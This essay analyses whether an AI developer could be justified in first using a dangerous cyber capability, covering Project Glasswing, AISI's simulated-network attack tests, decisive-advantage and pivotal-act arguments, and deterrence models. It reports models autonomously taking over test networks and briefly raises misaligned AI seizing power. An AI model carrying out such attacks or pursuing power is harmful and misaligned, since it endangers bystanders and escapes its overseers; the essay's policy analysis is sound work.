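# Criteria for deciding whether a developer should be first to use a dangerous AI capability

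## What using a dangerous AI capability first means

An AI developer is a company or state project that builds an AI system and controls access to it. A few developers now have systems with a dangerous capability, one that could cause severe harm at scale, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. First use is the first time anyone uses a given destructive capability on others. Whether a developer could ever be justified in going first resembles older questions in the ethics of preventive war and the history of the atomic bomb. It became a practical question in 2026, when AI models began to complete simulated attacks on entire company networks without human help.

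"First" has to be relative to a particular capability, because attackers have already been using weaker AI systems. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, in November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found Chinese state-sponsored groups using Claude in a campaign against roughly thirty organisations. A year later, an AI-powered hack knocked out online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A developer with a much stronger model would therefore be first only in using the capabilities that earlier models lacked.

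### Building, releasing and using

People who talk about "getting there first" tend to blur three decisions. A developer builds a capability by training a system that has it, releases the capability by letting outsiders work with the system, and uses the capability by directing the system against someone else's computers or arranging for another party to do so.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave more than fifty companies, including Google, Cisco and Microsoft, access through a programme called Project Glasswing, for defensive security work only. OpenAI released its own cyber-capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, much more widely in November 2026, but with restrictions. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI as saying that the public version has stricter safeguards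 against high-risk cyber work and that customers who want wider access must pass extra vetting. So the model OpenAI released differs from the one it built, even though both have the same name.

The distinction matters because a reason for one decision may not be a reason for the next. Developers often defend building a dangerous capability by saying that a worse actor might build it first. That argument supports having the capability, and only while the worse actor remains a contender, but it doesn't show that anyone should use it. The decisions also differ in how far a developer can reverse them. A developer can halt a training run or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can undo an attack. Deciding not to release a model also doesn't settle whether to use it. It may even make that question more pressing, since a developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself may be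 the only party able to use it.

### Attack, handover and repair

The most obvious kind of first use is an attack on a rival, to disable its systems or slow its work. The aim might be a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose one's preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that position) or a pivotal act (one action, taken with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic one). An attacking developer chooses the target, timing and method, but has much less control over how far the damage spreads or who ends up with the tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built its hacking tools in classified compartments, but a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked them in 2017. Attackers then used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, malicious programs that shut down hospitals, crippled shipping companies and, by War on the Rocks' figure, caused ten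 billion dollars of damage.

A developer can also hand the capability to a state that will use it. The developer controls whether to hand it over, and perhaps on what terms, but has very little control afterward. For example, the physicists Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein had real influence over whether the United States began work on an atomic bomb, but none over its use at Hiroshima. Telling a government about a capability doesn't count as handing it over. Anthropic briefed two US government bodies before it announced Mythos Preview, but it didn't give the model to a government partner to run in secret.

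The third kind of first use is repair, which means using the capability to find weaknesses and fix them before others can attack. It is the mildest kind because the owners of the software generally want the flaws found, but it belongs with the other two because the work turns up usable ways into systems that millions of other people depend on. Project Glasswing is the main example. Anthropic decides who gets access and whom to tell about a flaw, but it can't install the fixes. Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws by the spring of 2026, and War on the Rocks reported that fewer than one percent of them had a patch. Most water utilities and hospital networks lack the staff to act quickly on such findings. Anthropic also doesn't control how much time there is for repairs, and it estimated that others would match the model within six to 18 months.

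Sources disagree about how much defenders can repair in that time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defence, are fairly hopeful. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes defenders keeping an advantage by using AI to harden systems, detect intrusions and automate their response, provided they lay the groundwork now. War on the Rocks is pessimistic about the near term, arguing that an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to find and close all of them under procurement and approval processes that AI does not speed up. The patching figure supports the pessimistic view, but it is early and does not account for how serious the flaws are.

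A company that discloses a weakness so it can be repaired may also be handing it to someone who could exploit it. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected systems. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they aim to harden digital infrastructure before such capabilities come into wide use. One of the three was the NSA, which lists both cybersecurity and signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications, among its activities. A company that reports a broken cipher to the NSA so that others can replace it has also given the break to an agency with an interest in reading other people's messages, and the company can't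 control what the agency does with it. Replacing the cipher also doesn't protect data that has already been intercepted. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

### What the models can do

AISI's tests are the best public evidence that attack is a realistic option. The institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that humans would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

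AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the April version had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so a second company had matched the April score within weeks.

These targets were easy to attack because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and it began building a harder test.

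The result was Zero Energy, a simulated research company with three separate administrative domains, endpoint protection and encrypted or signed internal traffic. Its designers did not plant a way in. The task was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the top administrator account in the research domain. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

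Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats, some of them serious. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. The network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to intrusions, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break through defences to reach. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

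There is thus better evidence that models would succeed at repair than at attack. Models have been shown to find flaws, which is most of what repair requires of them. AISI's ranges didn't test whether models can succeed against people who are watching and fighting back, so a developer planning to disable a competent rival would be betting that they can. A developer has little time for either, since Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable cyber skill during 2027.

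### Four terms

Much of the argument about first use depends on a few terms from risk analysis and from the ethics and law of force.

*Necessity* means that no less harmful option would avert the threat about as well. If a rival's planned attack depends on one flaw in hospital software and the vendor can fix the flaw in time, breaking into the rival's servers is unnecessary.

*Proportionality* requires that the harm done not be excessive relative to the harm averted. Disabling a data centre to delay a rival's product by a month would be disproportionate if the data centre also ran a region's ambulance dispatch, even if no less harmful method could have caused the delay.

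The *counterfactual baseline* is what would have happened without an action, and the action's effect is the difference from that baseline. If a developer reports a flaw in January that the vendor would have found in March, the developer can take credit for two months of protection.

Action is *pre-emptive* if it is meant to stop an attack that is about to happen, and *preventive* if it is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. Cutting off a server minutes before it releases malware into a power grid is pre-emptive, while wrecking a rival's training run because the finished model might one day write such malware is preventive. Preventive action is harder to justify because it depends on a longer-range forecast and usually leaves more time to try other options.

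### Saunders's eight principles

No developer has published a test for first use as such. The nearest thing to a stated list of criteria comes from William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's Alignment and Superalignment teams and then resigned. In 2024 Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, set out eight principles. AGI here is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do roughly most things a human can. The first two principles cover any decision that carries some risk of disaster, and the rest are for races:

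1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At a minimum, involve people with no conflict of interest.
2. Impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit (Saunders ranks kinds of evidence and suggests a tenfold margin).
3. Have an exit strategy. Write down the conditions for leaving the race, such as a comfortable lead, and plan how to stop.
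4. Keep accurate race intelligence, so as not to run against an imagined competitor.
5. Work out how bad it would be if the opponent won, and set that against the dangers of racing.
6. Make a serious attempt at alternatives, including negotiation and recruiting the other side's scientists.
7. Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer keep to your principles. The safest default is then to leave.

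Saunders favors following rules over working out which action has the best consequences each time, because the person doing the calculation may have a false picture of the world, or may be biased, misinformed or manipulated, and will not be able to tell. There were plausible lesser-evil arguments for both joining the Manhattan Project and bombing Japan. He wants rules that work well in many possible worlds, including worlds in which the person following them is wrong. Philosophers call this approach rule consequentialism, which means choosing the rules that would have good results if people in similar situations adopted them, and then following those rules.

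He adds that he fears the consequences of acting more than those of holding back, because some failures are unrecoverable. A defender of first use can accept that some failures are unrecoverable but object that, if a rival's attack would be just as unrecoverable, this is no reason to fear acting more. The strength of the objection depends on how probable the rival's attack is and how soon it would come, which is why his scheme relies so heavily on race intelligence.

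Saunders's list fits first use imperfectly because he had building and releasing systems in mind. He started thinking about the question when an OpenAI executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a system at the company's "Critical" risk level. OpenAI has since assigned that level to both Astra models and released them with safeguards. Saunders says little about choosing a target or limiting harm to bystanders. In his sixth principle, he also counts sabotage among the possible alternatives to racing, though he wouldn't condone it today, by anyone other than a government, or against a party that wasn't behaving recklessly. But sabotage with a cyber-capable model would itself be the kind of attack a decision-maker is trying to judge, so it can't be the harmless option that makes first use unnecessary.

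### The questions to answer

Anyone deciding whether to be the first to use a dangerous capability needs to answer the questions below. The list starts with purpose because nobody can judge whether a gentler option would work "about as well" without knowing what it has to accomplish.

1. What is first use meant to achieve, and would it achieve that?
2. What could it set off, among rivals and everyone else?
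3. Is it necessary, or would something less harmful do?
4. Would someone else do the same anyway, and how much does that excuse?
5. Does the closest precedent, the bombing of Hiroshima, bear those answers out?
6. How should one compare the options when nobody knows the probabilities?
7. Who has the right to decide?
8. By what standard should others judge the decision afterwards?

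## What going first is meant to achieve

Defenders of first use mostly rely on one of three arguments. A developer, or the state behind it, could use its lead to stop a worse actor, to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic AI, or to find and repair weaknesses before anyone attacks them. Each argument depends on several premises, and confidence that all of them hold should fall quickly as the number of premises grows. Someone who is 80 percent confident of each of four premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 percent confident that all four hold.

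### Stopping a worse actor

This argument starts from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a term that Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition, which sets the bar at "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did much to spread the idea in 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, an essay urging the United States to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before China does. As a case for first use, the argument has four premises:

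1. An AI system can give its holder a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Our lead over the rival is long enough to gain that advantage and use it.
3. Using it would stop the rival.
4. We would use the resulting power better than the rival would.

Proponents think a short lead could be enough, because they expect AI systems to take over building better AI systems. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a sequence in which one side automates AI research, so its small lead grows quickly. That side then uses the larger lead to interfere with its adversaries' AI development while it builds an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects statements of this view, including Aschenbrenner's claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

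The argument depends most on the length of the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that a very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals who have today's systems, but not over rivals whose systems are only slightly behind. The first premise is therefore partly a claim about the lead, as well as about technology. Nobody knows how fast automated research would increase that lead. Mateusz points out that we don't know what conditions self-improvement requires or where its limits lie, and that the longer the project takes, the greater the role of luck in who gets there first.

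In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued by analogy with historical examples that a decisive advantage is possible even without a sudden jump. He later added a note that his original argument contained a big mistake. The conclusion could still be true, but the mistake leaves proponents relying more on a sudden jump.

The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that leads are short, at least in cyber capability. OpenAI matched Anthropic's April score in AISI's tests within weeks. This is fairly good evidence that a company can't count on being the only one with a capability for long, but weak evidence about the American lead over China, because both companies are American.

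Even with a long enough lead, a strike might fail. Amadori and colleagues list capabilities that could help it succeed, including cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, tightly coordinated drone swarms, and missile defences strong enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. But *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI progress is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter, and factories take time to build. The rival can also adapt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, with the Soviet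 "dead hand" system as a precedent. Such a system might let a state retaliate even after an attack had cut off its leaders.

Mateusz adds that much stronger powers often fail to impose their will, as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those wars are an imperfect comparison, since changing a country's government is a much larger task than disabling its data centres. But a rival can rebuild data centres, so the attacker would have to keep disabling them or control what the rival does next, which starts to resemble what the United States failed to do in those wars. Proponents have also left the advantage itself vague. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes the strategy, lists as open questions what the advantage would look like and whether destroying a rival's nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough.

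The last premise, that we would use the power better, is partly a judgement about political systems, and many people who would prefer an American-led world to a Chinese-led one will accept it. But it also assumes that people would still control the AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that the systems might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their builders didn't intend, and might take power themselves. If so, it makes little difference which side built them. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing makes loss of control more likely and also undermines liberal democracy, which was supposed to make the winner preferable. Other countries also wouldn't simply trust the winner's good intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes foreign governments' fear that a leader would use its advantage to threaten their survival, which might lead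 them to attack first.

These arguments support possessing a dangerous capability more than using it destructively, even as their proponents present them. Aschenbrenner proposed that, once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for rules against proliferation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition. Both plans call for gaining an advantage and bargaining with it. But if the rival refuses the deal, the leader has to either attack or back down. The arguments would support an attack only if the leader could show that its lead was long enough and that the attack would work, and so far nobody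 has shown either.

### The pivotal act

The case for a pivotal act doesn't depend on one's rivals being worse people. They need only be careless, or unlucky. It goes like this:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first careful group lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe AGI.
3. The first group can build an AI that is safe enough to direct and powerful enough to stop those projects.
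4. Nothing weaker would stop them in time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for the fourth premise in 2022. He argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to prevent others from building a dangerous one. People had looked for an act weak enough to be safe but strong enough to matter. Nobody had named one, and he took this as a sign that none exists. His usual example of a strong enough act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI systems run on. He didn't offer it as an actual plan, and later explained that he chose it to be frank about how frightening any sufficient act would be.

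The last two premises are in tension, because an act that has to accomplish more requires a more capable AI, which is harder to make safe. People who favour pivotal acts therefore want to use the least capable AI that could carry one out. Even so, an AI that could destroy chips all over the world would far exceed human ability in at least some fields.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2022 that planning such an act does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a company intends to shut down its competitors by force, other institutions will stop trusting it. Departing staff talk, so competitors find out, fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to win. Inside the company, an "us against the world" attitude gets harder to sustain as the team grows, and people begin to suspect one another. Once the company has the technology, its staff will feel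 pressure to use it before someone shuts them down, which is a terrible state of mind for making an irreversible decision.

Critch accepts the first two premises, with one change. If dangerous projects continue, the world has allowed them to, and the first group isn't the only party that can act. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible, and the outsiders can then help to regulate. Critch even agrees that humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI loose on the internet, but he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build and use them.

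Some evidence supports Critch's view that governments will act. According to a related announcement listed with Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So a government can cut off access to powerful models without anyone attacking a data centre. But the directive covered access to finished models, not the building of new ones, and American law has little effect on a project in a country that ignores it.

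Yudkowsky argues that gentler proposals seem gentle only because they are vague. One such proposal is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with a network of devices that would physically shut down any equipment running rogue AI. He asked who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Other defenders point out that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause harm oneself or less likely to lead to harm overall. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a test would do harm, but the lack of testing did much more harm. In the same way, a developer that refuses to act may cause no disaster itself and still make a disaster more likely. This is a fair point, but it supports the case for acting only once someone has shown that disaster is likely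 without the act.

A different reply is that a pivotal act need not be unilateral. A lasting international moratorium on dangerous AI would count as one, and limited AI systems could help governments enforce it, for instance by improving computer security and tightening control over chips. I think this reply is right as a matter of definition, but it removes most of what made the idea controversial. Critics add that governments are unlikely to agree to use a superhuman enforcement tool, so in practice a few people would use it and take everyone else by surprise.

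The argument depends most on the claim that nothing weaker would do, which is very hard to check in advance. Nobody has thought of a milder act, which is some evidence that none exists, but people were searching for a single dramatic act by one AI project, and Critch's alternative is a long process with many participants. Most of the disagreement seems to come from different beliefs about how likely disaster is by default and whether AI capability will jump suddenly, leaving no time for a process. For people who can't settle those questions, a critic in a later exchange suggested a useful test, which is to prefer an act that would do no harm if the assumptions behind it turned out to be wrong. Destroying the world's chips would fail that test.

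If all four premises were true, this argument would support destructive use more directly than either of the others, since destruction is the plan. But no system described publicly in 2026 comes close to satisfying the third premise. Taking over a simulated network with no human defenders is far easier than preventing everyone on Earth from building an AI. For now, the argument better supports preparing emergency tools under public control.

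### Defence before attack

The argument for repair is more modest. It is that software contains dangerous flaws that attackers' AI models will soon be able to find, and that the developer has a head start that defenders can use to fix enough of the important ones in time. The argument depends almost entirely on that last step. Anthropic was more fearful than its public optimism suggested. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a leaked draft announcement described Mythos as foreshadowing models able to exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

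Project Glasswing was an attempt to let defenders act first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with large technology companies. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published on 22 May, says that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

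Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,587 to be real, though they rated only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity bugs, and the maintainers had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) counts 1,596 disclosures of all severities across 281 projects, with 97 confirmed patches.

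The programme's newness, a reasonable explanation for the small number of fixes in May, is much less convincing six months later. Disclosure rules normally allow 90 days for a fix, and in May Anthropic expected many more patches soon. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the total had grown to 37,966 findings by 2 November, and that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 of them, about 0.6 percent, as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 15 of those fixes had been added since September.

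The 0.6 percent figure makes the programme look worse than it was, since most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that nobody had yet confirmed or reported. Of the roughly 5,100 valid findings that had reached maintainers, about 4 percent were marked fixed. The ledger may also miss fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that the ledger showed 202 fixes in September while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. These counts come from Anthropic's open-source scans, so they leave out flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Companies can repair their own code much faster than volunteers can. Anthropic says business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

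Even the generous figures leave thousands of reported flaws open because there aren't enough people to deal with them. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. In October it said it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It has since given maintainers a tool for requesting scans and sorting the results themselves, which moves some of the checking onto them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

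Severity matters here because fixing a few serious flaws could be worth more than fixing thousands of trivial ones. One flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website belongs to a bank. Maintainers have patched it. But Claude tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent of the same flaws.

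The first partners were also mostly organisations that could already defend themselves. War on the Rocks pointed out that when Glasswing began, the government had announced no way for a city water authority or a regional hospital to get this kind of scanning, and the US agency best placed to provide it had neither the authority nor the money. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, but it thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said it was a "huge, open question" how much the programme would help those with fewer resources. A water utility without access can still benefit if its suppliers fix their products, but only after it installs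 the updates.

How long the head start lasted depends on the competitor. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, doubts there was much of one. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and he complains that Anthropic withholds the details others would need to check this. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos is a large improvement over Anthropic's previous model, but they don't compare it with other companies' models. OpenAI caught up quickly in AISI's tests, but those tests measured attacks on networks, not finding flaws in code. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months.

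A rival with good safeguards doesn't give criminals the capability, so the head start over open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, matters more. If Haigh is right that open-weight models will catch up with the newest models during 2027, they could match the older Mythos Preview sooner. That gives defenders perhaps a year in all. At the rate maintainers have been fixing reported flaws, a year is not nearly enough for open-source software, but it may be enough for large companies to repair their most important products.

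The feared wave of attacks on these flaws hasn't shown up in the data so far. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck's Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the total number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, even though the number reported had risen sharply. Perhaps most of the flaws were never very useful to attackers, or attackers didn't yet have the models to use them. The figures fit either explanation, but only the first would be reassuring.

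Despite its poor record on patches, Glasswing is stronger evidence for defensive first use than any evidence for the other two arguments. It found real flaws, some of them serious, and people fixed some before any known attack. It also shows that a developer shouldn't search much faster than others can repair, because a growing store of unfixed flaws is dangerous if someone steals it. None of this supports a destructive first strike. An attack needs the flaw to stay open, so for each flaw a developer has to choose between attacking and repairing. It also can't assume that a flaw it keeps secret will stay secret, since Garrity counted 18 that someone had already patched before Anthropic reported them. If a developer saves a flaw in hospital software for use against a rival, the hospital stays exposed to anyone else who finds it.

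## What going first can set off

A first strike can do harm well beyond its target. Rival states may attack to stop the developer from gaining an advantage, and could do so before the strike if they expect one. Other attackers may copy the method, and other governments may treat the strike as permission for their own. The AI system may also attack targets that nobody gave it.

### Rivals may attack first

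A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to attack before that happens. Katzke and Futerman use this to argue against racing for superintelligence. People who favour a race assume that the winner would gain such an advantage and that governments understand this. If so, Chinese leaders will see an American project as a threat to China's survival, and they might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to stop it.

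On this view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence would mean, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals expected to win. Rivals who didn't grasp it wouldn't be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. Hiding the project would be hard because its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity would reveal it. And if the rivals expected to win, the race would be too close to leave the leader any time for safety. Rivals who can steal the research will keep up, and preventing the theft would give them more reason to attack.

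Attacking a nuclear power would also put a state's survival at risk, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the state might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war. They cite a war game in which players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since people in a game don't risk losing real cities.

Rivals may not distinguish a company's actions from its government's. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A private company that attacked a foreign laboratory could therefore bring retaliation on its whole country.

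### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

The leader could try to calm its rivals by promising not to use its advantage to threaten their survival, a policy that Patell and Guest call restraint. But the leader would have to keep this promise even after other states lose the power to punish it, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift* problem. A penalty that looks large today, such as a ruined reputation, may look trivial to a state that dominates everyone else. Intentions can also change, which is the *type shift* problem. Voters may replace a government that sincerely means no harm, and power may change the people who hold it.

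Patell and Guest adapt a standard model from international relations to show how much a leader would have to lose by breaking the promise. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The leader sends a signal, then the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate the rival. In a war, each side loses W. Under domination, the rival loses L, which is more than W. An aggressive leader gains D from domination, while a restrained leader gains nothing.

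Suppose the leader stakes its reputation on the promise and loses m by breaking it. An aggressive leader then gets D − m by breaking the promise and zero by keeping it, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least D. A loss that the leader takes whatever it does later, such as an expensive gesture of goodwill, doesn't help. Once an aggressive leader has lost m this way, it gets D − m if it dominates and −m if it doesn't, so it still prefers to dominate. Until it does, it has every reason to behave like a restrained leader.

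The same payoffs determine when the rival should attack. If it thinks the leader will dominate it with probability q, its expected loss from waiting is qL, so attacking is better once q exceeds W/L. A rival that considers domination ten times as bad as war should attack if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of domination. But domination requires that a decisive advantage is possible, that this leader gets one, and that the leader wants to use it against the rival. If the rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it sees a 12.5 percent chance of domination. The leader could bring that below 10 percent by lowering the rival's last estimate from 50 to 39 percent. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint is much more feasible under realistic uncertainty than when rivals are sure of the worst. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, and then the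 promise only has to hold until they do.

The model favors the attacker by assuming that an attack always removes the threat, but it still shows the danger of first use clearly. If the leader attacked one rival, all the others would learn a lot about the leader's intentions, which they are unsure about. If the last estimate rose from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of domination would rise to 20 percent. Defenders of first use can reply that a sufficiently successful strike would leave nobody able to attack, but such a strike requires a decisive advantage, which nobody has yet shown to be possible. Repair would alarm rivals much less, since fixing widely used software protects them too.

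### Commitments that might still work

Patell and Guest don't expect any single measure to be enough, but they think several together might be. The United States could require its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes. Whether such a law covered AI-enabled strikes would depend on its details. One bill, introduced in 2014, would have required consultation only for combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might not meet either condition.

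A stronger commitment would make it impossible for the leader's AI to help threaten another state's survival. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would also need to know that the leader had no secret system without the restriction. Even a system that always refused to design weapons might do scientific research that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

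The leader could also put something valuable at risk by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. To avoid losing them, the leader would have to capture the chips at the same time as it struck its rival, which is harder than striking the rival alone. A related idea is to disable important American systems automatically when there is credible evidence of an American first strike. The Iran nuclear deal had a similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions returned after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted otherwise. An automatic trigger would have to be very hard to set off falsely, because a rival could benefit from faking an American attack.

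Placing chips abroad seems more promising than most of these ideas because the chips should become more valuable as AI does, which partly answers the power shift problem. But Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept this loss of sovereignty today. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney writes that credible commitments are probably the best way to reduce the risk of a war caused by AI, but that they are very difficult to make. He warns that openness can backfire, since a country that learns more about a rival's progress may become more frightened.

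### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on threats instead of trust. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that capable states would probably make such threats anyway, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead.

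In IAPS's analysis of the proposal, Oscar Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

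He multiplies these to get about a 25 percent chance that sabotage works as its proponents predict. His figures also imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. These are one person's guesses, but if they are right, the proposal carries a serious risk of war.

The attacks could range from hacking a training run to missile strikes on data centres, or even a nuclear explosion high above the United States to destroy electronics. Critics object that there is no clear point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A leader could expand its data centres gradually without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Defenders reply that ambiguity can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, and it is probably more careful as a result. A rival could also start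 with small attacks to show where its limits are. This might work if the leader interpreted them correctly, but the leader might mistake them for the start of a war.

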